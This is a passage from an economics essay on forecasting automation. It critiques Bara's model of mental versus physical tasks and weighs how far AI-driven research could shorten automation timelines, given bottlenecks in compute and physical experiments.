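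Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions that assumption for physical work. He divides work into mental and physical tasks and assumes the physical ones are far more expensive, or impossible, to automate. If some essential physical work can never be automated, workers keep a fixed share of total income however much computing the economy has.

In Bara's example, computers need 10¹⁴ operations to replace an hour of mental work and 10²¹ to replace an hour of physical work. People work a billion hours a year, and computing capacity starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% a year. Computers could do all the mental work after 11.5 years, when capacity reaches 10²³, and all the physical work after 92 years, when it reaches 10³⁰. Between those two points, workers receive about half of all income.

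These dates shouldn't go into a forecast. Bara cites 10²² operations *per second* as the world's AI capacity in 2025, but then seems to use the same number as the total for a year. The annual total would be about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, enough in the example for computers to take over all the mental work immediately and the physical work in about six years. The example's labour supply, roughly 500,000 full-time workers, is also far too small, which makes automation look too easy. If an economy has enough computing for all its mental work but still employs accountants, that suggests computing isn't the main thing it lacks.

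Bara's general point still holds despite these problems. Office tasks and physical tasks can be automated decades apart, and if the physical ones are bottlenecks, automating nearly all office work may raise output much less than one would expect from the number of tasks automated. A forecaster should mark each remaining task as a likely bottleneck or not, for example by asking what would happen to the rest of the business if nobody could do more of that task.

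### Whether AI research shortens the wait

All these estimates could be too long if AI systems start doing the research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though these figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

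Both claims are about how much of the work AI does, not how fast research advances. If AI did 26% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, one step after another, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The companies' internal task lists are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Because O*NET's descriptions are too broad, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a detailed public list of AI research tasks that people could use to track the share AI has automated.

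Cunningham and Shetty's examples suggest that agents mostly found shallow improvements up to spring 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. AI systems helped with four recent records. Two AI contributions saved about 1% each by making the existing program run more efficiently, whereas Muon, a training method that people developed during the contest, saved 21%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his own training program over two days. The roughly 20 that helped made training about 11% faster, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking.

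These few examples come from one kind of research, and agents have improved since. The examples fit the apple-picking model but can't show how much further newer agents will reach. Cunningham and Shetty give a condition for AI research to speed itself up without human help. Each time agents' time horizon doubles, the agents must find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation. Whether they can depends on how many ideas lie just above their current reach, which nobody has measured.

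Research also needs experiments, and Epoch AI argues that a shortage of computing power to run them would probably prevent AI research from accelerating for long. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, is about 0.7. If research effort and experiments combine in the same way and start out equally important, and the number of experiments stays the same, ten times as many researchers would make progress 2.4 times as fast, and unlimited researchers would make it only five times as fast.

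Epoch AI admits that the evidence is poor and that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. If better ideas can replace experiments more easily than machines replace factory workers, the acceleration could last much longer. Restrepo's model also has no growth explosion when AI does science, but this result relies on his assumption that computing grows at a fixed rate. It would no longer follow if AI research made computing grow ever faster.

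The need for experiments is much greater outside software. Epoch AI's researchers looked at 14 O*NET tasks for medical scientists and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. Just one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system can test a change to a program thousands of times overnight, but finding out whether a drug causes harm after two years takes far longer.

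AI may still reduce the number of trials. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) argues that this depends on whether the results of trying different ideas follow a pattern. If similar drugs tend to have similar effects, for example, a system can learn from past trials which drugs to test next. If the results are unrelated, it has to test each drug, however well it reasons.

A forecaster can allow for this by dividing the expected wait into work that AI could speed up and work that has to happen in the physical world. Suppose that of the 15 years expected for towel folding, nine go to software research and six to building better hands, recording chores and testing robots in homes. If AI made the software research five times as fast, the average wait would fall to 7.8 years. That would raise the chance of success within five years, if the task is research-bound, from 28% to 47%,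 and the overall forecast for the end of 2031 from 42% to 53%. Even if the software research took no time, the six years of physical work would remain.
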